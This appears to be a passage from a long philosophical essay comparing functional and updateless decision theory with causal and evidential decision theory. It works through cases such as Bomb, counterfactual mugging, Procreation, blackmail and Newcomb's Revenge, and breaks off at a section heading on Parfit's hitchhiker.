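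*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes the agent's death as a downside of its policy. It compares the predictor to an extortionist who attacks only the companies that he expects to pay. A company that refuses to pay will almost never be attacked, but refusing is expensive if the extortionist misjudges the company and attacks. The essay doesn't claim that this proves the critics wrong, since they evaluate the choice in the bad outcome while defenders evaluate the policy. Its author doubts that the word "rational" settles which of them is right.

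Bentham's Bulldog replied to the argument from rarity by saying that it makes no difference how rarely the situation comes up. Some FDT supporters had objected to his phrase "for no benefit", since an agent benefits from being disposed to take Left. But once she sees the bomb, she knows that she will gain nothing by taking Left.

He also described a case in which the UDT agent's loss is common. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor then guesses, with 99.9% accuracy, whether a given sleeper would painfully cut off her own leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit. He wakes her only if he thinks she would. Being awake is very good for her. Under the prior, an agent with the policy of cutting off her leg has a 99.9% chance of waking, and one without it has a 0.1% chance. The first policy is better unless losing the leg is almost as bad as never waking up, so the UDT agent cuts off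 her leg thirty years later, when nothing she does can affect whether she woke.

A UDT agent burns in Bomb only if the predictor makes a mistake, but in the sleeping case she loses her leg when the predictor is right, which is nearly always. Her defenders therefore can't attribute the loss to bad luck. They can say that she got thirty years of waking life because she is someone who would give up the leg, but Bentham's Bulldog would answer that she has already had those years and can still keep the leg.

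## Counterfactual mugging and judging choices by the prior

Bentham's Bulldog designed the sleeping case to embarrass updateless theories, but people sympathetic to those theories had been discussing a case with a common loss since Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced it. Omega, the usual name on LessWrong for an honest being that predicts people extremely well, approaches an agent and tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. Nothing else depends on her answer, and she will never meet Omega again.

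Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times (-\$100) + 0.5 \times \$10{,}000 = \$4{,}950$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the agent first hears of the offer after the coin has landed, so she had no chance to bind herself to paying. Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* explains that UDT prescribes paying, while CDT and EDT prescribe refusing. The CDT agent refuses because paying can't change how the coin landed. The EDT agent refuses because she already knows that it landed tails, so paying would tell her nothing new about it. UDT prescribes paying even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *q*, then on heads payers receive the $10,000 with probability *q* and refusers with probability 1 − *q*, and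 paying is the better policy as long as *q* is above 50.5%.

The agent knows how the coin landed and what each act will cost her, so paying violates both Guaranteed Payoffs and Don't Make Things Worse. About half of all agents disposed to pay end up in her position, so her defenders can't say that this hardly ever happens, as they do in Bomb. Her critics can't appeal to the horror of burning to death, since she would lose only money.

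One commenter on Nesov's post argued for paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. If Omega told her that she would have received $10,000 had she been someone who pays on tails, she would certainly wish she were. The commenter added that if she wants to be someone who pays when Omega asks, she had better pay when it asks. Another reader replied that heads and tails are no longer equally likely, because the coin has already landed. Supporters of Guaranteed Payoffs can grant that it is good to be someone who pays, but they deny that this makes it rational to pay.

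People's intuitions about the case vary with how it is told. According to LessWrong's entry on it, Yudkowsky argued that most people will agree to pay if Omega is a regular part of their environment and often makes such offers. This is weak evidence for UDT, because if the agent expects Omega to come back and judge her by what she did last time, paying has good effects and a CDT agent will pay too.

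Another commenter offered a more familiar version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery, at $100 each, for a prize of $10,000. You are out when its van calls, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. The ticket loses, and he asks you for the $100. One reader thought you owe it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you will still live next door to Bob, and you may want more such favours from him. Another reader pointed out that Bob might have handed over the prize even to a neighbour who would never have repaid him for a losing ticket. In that case, a policy of not repaying him loses nothing even when judged in advance, unlike a policy of refusing to pay Omega.

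### Vaniver's bet

Vaniver, a commenter who worked at MIRI, used a smaller case to attack Guaranteed Payoffs directly. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin. She can demand $2 if she calls it correctly, and can either pay $1 or back out if she doesn't. The predictor will pay her the $2 only if he predicts that she would have paid after losing, and the bet has no effect on the rest of her life.

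Suppose she calls heads and the coin lands tails. Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to refuse to pay, since paying costs her a dollar and gains her nothing. But the predictor would have foreseen this and would not have paid her if she had won. Her bets are therefore worth nothing, while an agent who pays when she loses gains an average of 50 cents per bet. Vaniver complained that the principle prevents an agent from cooperating with herself across the coin's possible outcomes.

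The bet is much less strange than Bomb, and many people would feel that she should pay, perhaps partly because she agreed to it. People think they should keep their word even when it leaves them worse off, and a CDT agent can share this attitude if she assigns enough disutility to breaking a promise. Nesov's agent never agreed to anything, so her case is the better test. Vaniver also admitted that moving from considering only what an act affects to considering hypothetical versions of oneself needs some justification, and said the case for doing so had not been as compelling as he would like.

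A reply to his comment gave an example with no predictor. Someone who has committed no crime does best to say so when asked. But if she speaks only when she is innocent, others can infer her guilt from her silence. If she also doesn't want to lie, she may decide never to answer such questions. When she is innocent, she then accepts some suspicion for the sake of a situation she isn't in. People do behave like this, though they usually also expect to be asked again.

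### The gambler who has lost

Demski defended taking Left in Bomb by comparing it to a gamble. An agent who takes Left has odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. Demski compared the objection that she burns in the remaining case to the complaint of a gambler who loses a bet at those odds and then says it no longer looks rational. In Demski's view, it was still right to bet according to the odds.

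This is right about the gambler, but the comparison has the same weakness as the comparison with passengers whose plane crashes. The gambler placed her bet before the dice fell, while the agent in Bomb chooses after seeing the bomb. Guaranteed Payoffs applies only to choices an agent has yet to make, so it does not imply that a good bet was irrational because it lost.

A closer comparison is a gambler who has lost but not yet paid, and who can leave without anyone stopping her or thinking worse of her. This is roughly Vaniver's bet. The two sides disagree about whether she should pay, so the comparison with gambling can't settle the dispute.

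Demski further replied that the two sides mean different things by a decision problem. Suppose someone describes Bomb only by saying that Left is certain to be terrible and Right is certain to be mildly bad, with no mention of a predictor. CDT and EDT treat this as the same problem as before. UDT treats it as a very different one and prescribes Right, because there is no longer another situation that the agent's choice could improve. Demski accepted a version of Guaranteed Payoffs for agents who were certain of everything even under the prior, but rejected the principle for agents who became certain later.

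### Constructions

In another comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski proposed that nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he called the problem's construction. In Bomb, the construction is the predictor's procedure, which puts some agents in front of a bomb and others in front of an empty box. MacAskill begins after the agent has seen the bomb. But his description includes the predictor's error rate, so Demski thought it fair to insist on counting the other outcomes too and scoring agents across the whole construction. Agents who take Left score better by this measure.

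Demski's rule seems reasonable, but Bomb passes it. If the predictor tests enough agents who would take Left, she will eventually put one of them in front of a live bomb. Counterfactual mugging requires far fewer agents, because Omega will ask about fifty out of a hundred payers for $100. These agents are really in the situation described, and we can still ask what they should do in it. MacAskill was asking about that act, whereas Demski's rule is a way to score their policy.

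In a later essay, Demski made the idea more precise. He defined a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness, so that one can test how the procedure does. A problem's statistics may be wrong for some procedures. In the smoking lesion case, smokers are supposed to be more likely to have the lesion, but CDT agents smoke whether they have it or not, so this would be false of a population of CDT agents. Demski concluded that a problem tests a procedure fairly only if it is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives the agent match what would happen to agents who use that procedure.

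He found two definitions of calibration that favour different theories. The first requires the agent's probabilities to be correct given what she observes. An agent whom Omega asks for $100 can then be certain that the coin landed tails, and UDT gets the best average result. The second requires her probabilities to be correct given that someone is consulting her decision procedure, including Omega when it works out what she would do.

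The second definition changes counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega models her only when the coin lands heads. Her procedure then gets the request for $100 once whichever way the coin lands, in Omega's model if heads and in reality if tails. So when she gets the request, she should consider heads and tails equally likely. If she cares about what happens to the real agent, paying has an expected value of $4,950 by her current probabilities, so even an agent who updates will pay. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, because she no longer knows how the coin landed.

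Demski leaned towards the first definition because it seemed to cover more problems, but he thought both captured something meaningful. The agent knows she is making a costly choice only under the first definition, and UDT does better there because Demski scores procedures by their average results. He described this as treating decision theory as designing an agent rather than advising someone already in a situation. Someone who wants advice after the coin has landed has no obvious reason to care about the average.

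### The best strategy in a game tree

Game theorists represent a game played over time as a tree, where either chance or a player decides what happens at each branching point. A strategy assigns an act to each point where the player might have to choose. Demski suggested reading UDT as the simplest theory of one-player games. Under UDT, the player should follow the strategy with the highest expected utility from the start of the tree. CDT also requires the strategy to be the best one from every later point onward, which he called subgame-optimality. In counterfactual mugging, paying is best from the start, but refusing is best once the coin has landed tails.

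In an ordinary one-player tree, the extra rule makes no difference to what actually happens, although this description makes UDT look like ordinary game theory with an unnecessary rule removed. Suppose the player remembers everything and her payoff depends only on the path she takes. If she could do better from some point that she has a chance of reaching, changing her strategy there would raise her total, so her original strategy wasn't the best from the start. Updating makes no difference in MacAskill's sandwich case for the same reason.

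The extra rule matters in counterfactual mugging because what she gets on heads depends on what she would do on tails. An ordinary tree can't show this dependence directly. One can include Omega's model of her as a second point where she chooses, and stipulate that she can't tell the two points apart. But then she doesn't know how the coin landed when she chooses, and paying is best by her updated probabilities too. This gives the same result as Demski's second definition of calibration. If she does know that she is real and that the coin landed tails, the conflict arises only if one goes beyond the standard theory, so one can't use that theory to show that UDT is right about it.

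### What the sandwich objection leaves open

MacAskill used the sandwich example to claim that expected utility under the prior is not a compelling standard for comparing decision theories, and that FDT doesn't even do well by it. Demski replied that a policy can respond to what the agent learns about her tastes, which is a good answer to the second claim. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a later LessWrong discussion, describing learning as reacting to new information in the way your past self would have wanted.

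Neither reply gives much reason to find the standard compelling. An agent who updates would also order the same sandwich, so the example doesn't show whether to trust the prior when it conflicts with what the agent now knows. Demski also explained that Yudkowsky and Soares had not mentioned this standard in their paper because they had concentrated on cases where the agent is uncertain about logic. In those cases, it is unclear what expected utility under the prior means.

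### Updating as a change in what the agent cares about

An agent who knows that the coin landed tails may still care about what would have happened on heads. This is one suggested reason why she should give it any weight. On this view, an agent who updates has stopped caring about it.

An agent who updates drops the worlds that she has ruled out. But she would make exactly the same choices if she kept her old probabilities *p(w)* and multiplied the utility *u(w, π)* of following policy π in each world *w* by a number *c(w)*, equal to 1 in the worlds that she still thinks possible and 0 in the others:

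$$\sum_{w} p(w)\; c(w)\; u(w, \pi)$$

Her choices don't show whether she has stopped believing in the heads world or has only stopped caring about it. On the second interpretation, updating narrows her values. Her earlier self had a reason to object to that, just as most people would object to a drug that made them stop caring about their friends.

This is a clever description, but the mathematics applies equally to any case of learning. Someone who sees that it is sunny and leaves her umbrella at home makes the same choice as someone who has stopped caring what happens to her in the rain. It would be odd to say that seeing the sun changed her values, because she has learned that it isn't raining and there is nobody getting wet for her to care about.

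The case would be different if the heads world existed. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a coin toss that depends on a quantum event has both results, in different branches of reality. By being someone who pays, the agent could then be giving up $100 so that another version of her receives $10,000, which looks like ordinary generosity. Nesov ruled this out in a postscript by asking readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in almost every branch, so that practically no version of her receives the money.

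In his later essay, Demski tried to accommodate both attitudes. An agent may be uncertain which worlds she ought to care about, and one can represent this by dividing the possible worlds into groups. Her policy must then be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better for one group without doing worse for another. If all the worlds are in one group, she behaves like a UDT agent. If the groups are small enough, Demski suggests, it is right for her to update fully. She may then refuse to pay Omega because she wants money in the real world, and how the coin landed helps determine which world is real. Demski said he had not fully worked this out.

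The idea becomes clearer with a symmetric version of the mugging, which a LessWrong commenter proposed. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. She has four possible policies:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
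| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |

In the original mugging, paying is better if the coin lands heads and refusing is better if it lands tails, so neither policy is better in both cases. Demski's condition therefore allows refusing. In the symmetric version, always refusing is worse than always paying however the coin lands, so the condition rules it out even for someone who cares only about the actual world.

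Guaranteed Payoffs still requires her to refuse each time, provided she knows what she would have done on the other side of the coin. Once she has seen how the coin landed, what she would have done on the other side is fixed, and refusing leaves her $100 richer than paying. An agent who follows the principle is therefore certain to get nothing, while one who violates it is certain to get $9,900. This seems a stronger case for UDT than the original mugging, because nobody who always pays ends up with less than someone who always refuses. Causal decision theorists will still say that each payer could have had another $100 by refusing, just as they say that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem could have had more by taking both boxes.

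Changing the agent's values can also make UDT agree with MacAskill. In the discussion of selfish agents in Bomb, a commenter suggested that such an agent could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only agents who have seen a bomb after failing to bind themselves to taking Left. UDT would then prescribe Right. The reply was that she would then have different, perhaps rather alien, values instead of the selfish ones she started with, and that humans can't reliably commit themselves to new values anyway.

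### How far back the prior lies

If an agent uses her current beliefs as her prior, UDT recommends the same choices as a theory that updates. UDT differs from its rivals only if the prior comes from some earlier point, and the description of a problem doesn't always specify which point. Demski considers this a disadvantage of UDT. CDT and EDT can work from the agent's present beliefs, with some causal information added for CDT, but UDT needs a prior from before those beliefs were formed.

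*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the probability of one half in Nesov's calculation comes from. A reader who hears about the case today might still face the toss, so she can use her current probability. But the agent in the story never thought about the coin before Omega told her how it had landed, so if she uses one half, it has to be the probability she would have given the coin, or ought to have given it, had she considered it earlier.

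Perhaps she can judge her policy from the moment just before the toss. A commenter on Nesov's post showed why the choice of moment matters by inventing No-mega, who is as honest and accurate as Omega. No-mega gives people $10,000 if they would have refused to pay Omega, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that, before she meets either of them, the agent thinks she is equally likely to meet Omega or No-mega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. Paying is better only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%.

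Several commenters thought it answered the objection that, when Omega appears, the agent can see that it isn't No-mega. Another pointed out that ignoring No-mega for this reason looks like updating, which a UDT agent is not supposed to do. Responding differently to Omega and No-mega doesn't help her either, because No-mega pays her according to how she would respond to Omega.

A better reply is that we can also imagine a being that rewards people for paying Omega. If the agent thinks this being is as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out and she should pay. But her decision then depends on how likely she once thought various strange beings were, and it's hard to see how anyone could estimate that well. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs needs to know only that the coin landed tails and that Omega is asking for $100.

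### When the coin is a mathematical fact

The choice of prior is harder if Omega uses the millionth digit of π instead of a coin toss. Suppose it asks for $100 if the digit is odd and, if the digit is even, pays $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid. The digit turns out to be odd. Someone who had not calculated it would have given each possibility a probability of one half, so for her a policy of paying was worth $4,950. But the digit could never have been even, and standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Under a prior that obeys this rule, the same policy is certain to lose $100.

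To get the answer UDT gives with a real coin, the agent therefore needs a prior that omits some mathematical truths. Demski regards the choice of which truths to include as one of the main philosophical problems for supporters of UDT. A prior that includes very few may bind the agent to a plan that a little arithmetic would have shown to be bad, while one that includes everything she can work out will lead her to refuse to pay.

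In the discussion where Yudkowsky described learning, a commenter proposed that an agent be only partly updateless, updating on the results of her own calculations but not on what she observes. She would then pay when Omega tosses a coin and refuse when it uses a digit of π. The advantage is that she would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter admitted that the agent would lose money if Omega often used mathematical facts, but doubted that this would be common.

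The writer who had started the discussion replied that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's arguments against one. For example, someone who reads the digit off a calculator both observes a screen and learns the result of a calculation. The writer also worried that agents who stay updateless about mathematics might be able to take advantage of those who don't.

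The proposal will not satisfy supporters of Guaranteed Payoffs either. In both cases the agent is certain that if she pays, she will lose $100 and get nothing for it. If that is a good reason to refuse when the loss depends on π, it seems just as good a reason when the loss depends on a coin.

### Possibilities that the prior left out

A prior can also be wrong because the agent failed to think of something. *Open-minded updatelessness* examines this problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Alice plays against a predictor, who works out how she will respond and then moves first. He will swerve if her policy is to drive straight even when he does, and otherwise he will drive straight. Under UDT, she therefore doesn't swerve, even if she sees him driving straight at her.

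Now suppose that some predictors are crazy, and drive straight whatever she does. To put illustrative numbers on this, let Alice get 10 units of utility if only the predictor swerves, 0 if only she does, and −90 if they crash. If the chance that he is crazy is *c*, her policy of never swerving is worth

$$10(1-c) - 90c = 10 - 100c$$

and a policy of swerving when he drives straight is worth 0. She should be prepared to crash only if *c* is below 10%.

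But Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so her prior leaves them out. She realizes that the predictor might be crazy only when she sees him driving straight at her. If she is what the essay calls closed-minded, she keeps to her original policy and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and follows the policy that would then have been best. If the answer is 20%, never swerving would have been worth −10, so she swerves.

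This seems a clear improvement, and the essay argues for it partly because AI systems might otherwise commit to plans before considering everything relevant. But it doesn't make UDT compatible with Guaranteed Payoffs. If Alice decides she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 5%, then never swerving was worth 5 units. She will therefore drive into a crash she can see coming and could easily avoid.

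Being open-minded can also let others exploit Alice. A normal predictor may realize that driving straight at her will remind her of crazy predictors and make her swerve. She could protect herself by ignoring new possibilities whenever considering them would let someone exploit her, but then she would sometimes follow a policy that she now thinks was bad from the start. The essay shows that no version of open-mindedness avoids both problems in every case, and favors the version that allows some exploitation.

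It does not settle how Alice should decide what her prior ought to have been. She isn't supposed to use everything she has learned since, because that would be updating. An agent who has just heard from Omega can't say she should have expected tails all along, because nothing she knew before the toss favoured it. The digit of π is different because she could have calculated it before Omega arrived, and someone who thinks she should have done so can say her prior ought to have included it.

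## Procreation and blackmail

A prior can also date from a time when it was not yet settled whether the agent would ever exist. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz used this possibility to argue against FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), before MacAskill published Bomb. Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions and resubmission. The editors rejected it because it had already been revised once, and Schwarz then published parts of his report along with his reasons for thinking the theory wrong. In two of his cases, Procreation and Blackmail, an agent who follows FDT knowingly takes the worse payoff.

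### A son who reasons like his father

In Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant probability that he would not exist, and he would much rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children.

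Suppose existing is worth 100 units of utility to him, the misery would cost him 10, and never existing counts as 0. Let *q* be the probability that he would not exist if FDT recommended staying childless. It may be below 1 because his father might have had a child by accident, or might not have followed FDT after all. The son compares

$$\text{Have children: } 100 - 10 = 90 \qquad\qquad \text{Stay childless: } 100(1-q)$$

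and has children if *q* is above 10%. The CDT agent stays childless, because he can't affect what his father did. So does the EDT agent, who already knows that he exists and learns nothing more about it from his own choice. Both compare 100 with 90.

The FDT agent also knows that he exists and that having children will leave him 10 units worse off. He may be unsure which theory his father followed, but this doesn't change what he will get from either choice. Having children therefore violates both Guaranteed Payoffs and Don't Make Things Worse.

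In Bomb and counterfactual mugging, many of the agents disposed to take the worse payoff never have to take it, but in Procreation every follower of FDT who faces the choice loses the 10 units. Procreation involves no coin toss and no predictor who could make a mistake.

Bentham's Bulldog's sleeper also suffers a common loss, but her willingness to cut off her leg is part of why she was woken. The son's disposition had no such effect, because his father chose before the son had any dispositions. Schwarz agreed that it makes sense to credit a theory with the good effects of being disposed to follow it, as an engineer would when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. But an engineer designing the son would not make him follow FDT, because the son would lose 10 units by following it and gain nothing.

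A UDT agent has children only if his prior leaves open whether he exists. If his prior takes his existence as given, the best policy is to stay childless. He can't have held the first kind of prior at any point in his life, so he has to construct it, and deciding how far back a prior should lie is hardest in this case.

### Whether the father's choice depends on the son's

Some defenders of FDT say nobody could be in the son's position. A commenter under Schwarz's post argued in 2019 that the case leads to a regress. If each father in the family follows FDT, each has children only because his own father would otherwise have had none. The first father had no such reason, so he would have stayed childless and the family would never have begun.

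But the first father might simply have wanted children. His son could have good but misleading evidence that his father didn't want children and was following FDT. The son would then have children for the reason Schwarz gives, and the grandson could correctly believe the same about the son, so only the son has to be mistaken.

In 2022 another commenter objected that the father's existence did not depend on the choice in the way the son's does. The commenter concluded that the father had no reason to accept a miserable life, and that something about his decision must have been different. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the son has reason to believe they faced the same choice. He was willing to be corrected but wanted to see FDT properly applied to the case.

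The commenter is right that the father's beliefs matter. If the father never thought his own existence was at stake, he faced a different problem from his son's, and FDT could recommend different acts to each of them. If he held the same belief about his own father that his son holds about him, both had the same reason to have children.

It is less clear how alike the two men must be in other respects. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats an agent as a decision algorithm combined with particular credences and utilities. If the son can infer from his own choice what his father would have done only when all of these match, then *q* is close to zero for any real father and son, and FDT recommends staying childless. But such a strict standard would also weaken the case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since few predictors would have an exact copy of the agent to consult.

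A looser standard raises a problem that Schwarz described in his report. Suppose FDT recommends one act in the son's problem and another in a slightly different problem that his father faced. When the son imagines FDT recommending a different act to him, he has to decide whether its recommendation to his father changes too. If it does, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in a different problem.

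MacAskill doubted that there is any fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagined a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of its answer exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different functions if it means "negative". If MacAskill is right, whether the father's decision was the output of the son's procedure may depend on how one describes the two men. This is a problem for FDT, but it also weakens Procreation as a counterexample, because the case requires FDT to give a definite recommendation.

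### Giving both sons the same kind of father

A commenter in January 2022 objected instead that Procreation gives CDT and FDT agents unequal options. A CDT agent chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while an FDT agent chooses between a miserable life and no life at all. If so, the CDT agent's higher score doesn't show that CDT is the better theory.

One could instead compare sons whose fathers followed the same theory as they do. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that every father faced the choice and that those who decided against children had none. Suppose also that the FDT fathers believed what the FDT son believes, and so had children. The sons then do as follows:

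| Father's theory | Son follows FDT | Son follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| FDT | 90 (has children) | 100 (stays childless) |
| CDT | 0 (never exists) | 0 (never exists) |

When father and son share a theory, the FDT son gets 90 and the CDT son gets 0. But if one holds the father's theory fixed, the CDT son never does worse than the FDT son, and does better if the father followed FDT. Newcomb's problem raises the same dispute, over whether to hold the prediction fixed.

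The comparison between matched fathers and sons also counts a son who never exists as a failure of CDT. Among the sons in the table who face the choice, the one who follows CDT does better. FDT agents do better in Procreation in a meaningful statistical sense if theories run in families and one counts the sons who are never born, though Schwarz wrote in the comments that he could see no such sense. Someone choosing a theory for a line of descendants, and wanting the line to continue, would have reason to choose FDT, but the son is choosing only for himself, after his ancestors have already chosen.

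### Blackmail

In Schwarz's other case, Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out and is considering blackmailing him. If he refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his indiscretion also becomes public, and both suffer. Donald would be better off paying, and because Stormy knows this, it is in her interest to threaten him. If she knew that he would expose her anyway, she would leave him alone.

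Schwarz then supposes that the secret would ruin the agent, who can keep it hidden by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how the agent will react, but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT might receive a threat. The agent is also certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so deterring future blackmailers gives him no reason to refuse.

Let *c* be the sum demanded, *L* the loss if the secret comes out, and ε the probability that the blackmailer threatens someone who will refuse. Suppose she always threatens people who will pay. Those people lose *c*, while those who would refuse lose ε*L* on average, so FDT and UDT prescribe refusing if

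$$\varepsilon < \frac{c}{L}$$

If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than once in a million times. At one mistake in ten million, refusers lose 10 cents on average and payers lose $1. The commenter who raised the difference between father and son also complained that Schwarz had overlooked this calculation, since FDT recommends paying a small enough demand if the blackmailer is fallible. Schwarz answered that FDT still forbids paying even $1 to some possible blackmailer who is highly but not perfectly reliable. Both claims follow from the formula, though a real person could hardly be confident that a blackmailer was as reliable as Schwarz's example requires.

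Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a less extreme case, Mechanical Blackmail. The blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. By the formula, the agent should refuse if the blackmailer mistakes refusers for payers less than 0.1% of the time. At 0.09%, refusers lose an average of $900. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent would then refuse even while holding the letter and knowing that the blackmailer had predicted wrongly. They add that the agent would pay if the error rate were "0.011%", which seems to be a slip for 0.11%, since at the printed figure refusing would cost only $110 on average.

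The claim that people who would refuse receive fewer threats is easily confused with the claim that refusing is rational for someone who has received one. The first claim is causal, and a causal decision theorist can accept it, because the blackmailer responds to a disposition that the agent already has. But for someone who has received a threat, as Schwarz put it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." She will lose $1,000,000 by refusing and $1,000 by paying, and the threats that other refusers have avoided don't help her.

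Getting from the first claim to the second requires a premise such as No Self-Effacement, which says that if a commitment is rational, the acts that result from it are rational too. Bentham's Bulldog pointed out that supporters of FDT have to argue for such a premise, because other theories distinguish useful dispositions from rational acts. Even with the premise, the defence of refusing blackmail doesn't carry over to Procreation. A CDT agent who could bind himself before the blackmailer made her prediction would bind himself to refuse, but the son could never have gained anything by binding himself to have children, because he already existed by the time he could do so.

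Schwarz thinks an agent would be insane not to pay the $1, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

### Which agents end up better off

Supporters of FDT often say that its verdicts must be right because FDT agents get more of what they want. Schwarz replied that this depends on how one measures success. Among agents who have already received the threat, those who follow CDT do much better than those who follow FDT. But FDT often does better if one also counts how often agents receive threats, at least when the agents are purely selfish.

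Schwarz preferred to ask which theory gets better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better by this test, though he admitted he couldn't prove that his test was the more adequate one. It seems to assume much of what is in dispute, because under UDT an agent should consider how her choice affects which problems she faces. Demski's scoring by average results is biased toward UDT instead.

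Schwarz also argued that agents don't need FDT to resist blackmail. Suppose Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin himself and Stormy than submit to her. Refusing then has the best consequences by his own values, so CDT recommends it, and Stormy has no reason to threaten him if she knows what he is like. His refusal also satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs, since the payoffs in that principle are utilities and he prefers exposure to submission. Schwarz said that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others.

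The commenter who defended FDT on paying small demands objected that this abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. He compared thought experiments to software tests, in which a decision theory takes a problem as input, outputs a strategy and receives a score. Changing the agent's goals changes the test. The objection is fair for a Donald who cares only about money and reputation, since he has no pride to act on. But Schwarz was addressing a different question, whether evolution or a designer would have to favour agents who follow FDT, and his example shows that they need not. Schwarz also replied that somebody must first decide what counts as passing the tests.

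### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every problem, since someone can always punish the people who follow it. They limit their claim to what they informally call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair. They say that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT across fair problems, and that they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair one in which it does worse than a rival theory.

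Schwarz later offered a case he called Newcomb's Revenge in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. A transparent box contains $1,000, and the agent can take an opaque box alone or both boxes. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she thinks the agent would two-box in the original Newcomb's problem, and nothing if she thinks the agent would one-box. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon is right, people who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and people who would two-box leave with $1,001,000.

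Schwarz saw no reason to think Newcomb's Revenge less fair than Newcomb's problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness does separate the two. In Newcomb's Revenge the money depends on what the agent would do in a different problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly exclude an almost identical case. Excluding it doesn't show that it is better to be a one-boxer, though. If an agent will face one of the two problems, and the predictors never err, one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is the better disposition only if her chance of facing that problem is more than about 50.03%. A commenter argued that real life contains few situations like Newcomb's Revenge but many like Newcomb's problem, because people often decide whether to trust others by judging their character. Schwarz suspected that this argument depends on an oversimplified picture of what people want, since most also care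 about integrity and doing the right thing.

In his report, Schwarz made the more serious objection that "depends" in the definition can mean different things. If it refers to evidence, EDT will often do better than FDT on fair problems. If it refers to what the agent can bring about, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. FDT may well do best on a reading that suits it, but Schwarz knew of no independent standard by which it always does.

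Some defenders use "unfair" in another sense. A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* called Bomb unfair because it arises in almost no possible futures, and compared it to blackmail. One could also call it unfair when an agent who refuses blackmail is threatened anyway, since that is rare too. But rarity is not part of Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, and it would not excuse the loss in Procreation, because every FDT agent in the son's position suffers it.

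In 2020 a commenter devised a case, which Schwarz restated, that involves neither a predictor nor the question of who exists. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back, though he owes her nothing and she can do nothing to him if he refuses. She convinces him that on Monday, while reading about FDT, she worked out that it would recommend returning the $9. This amused her so much that she paid him $20. Had FDT recommended keeping the money, she would have paid him only $10.

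An FDT agent in Fred's position compares $11 ($20 − $9) with $10 and returns the $9. A CDT agent keeps the $20. Alice doesn't need to know which theory Fred follows and pays him $20 either way, so both agents start with $20 and the CDT agent finishes $9 ahead.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a related difficulty in a footnote. If someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the FDT agent always loses, while other agents may not. They think one should compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for acting like a copy of himself. By analogy, one could compare the FDT version of Fred with a CDT version whose Alice had worked out what CDT recommends. She would have paid him $10, which he would keep, so the FDT agent would finish $1 ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know a principled, general way to match up such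 problems. The comparison also doesn't change the fact that Fred has $20 in his wallet on Friday, all of which Guaranteed Payoffs requires him to keep.

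## Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem

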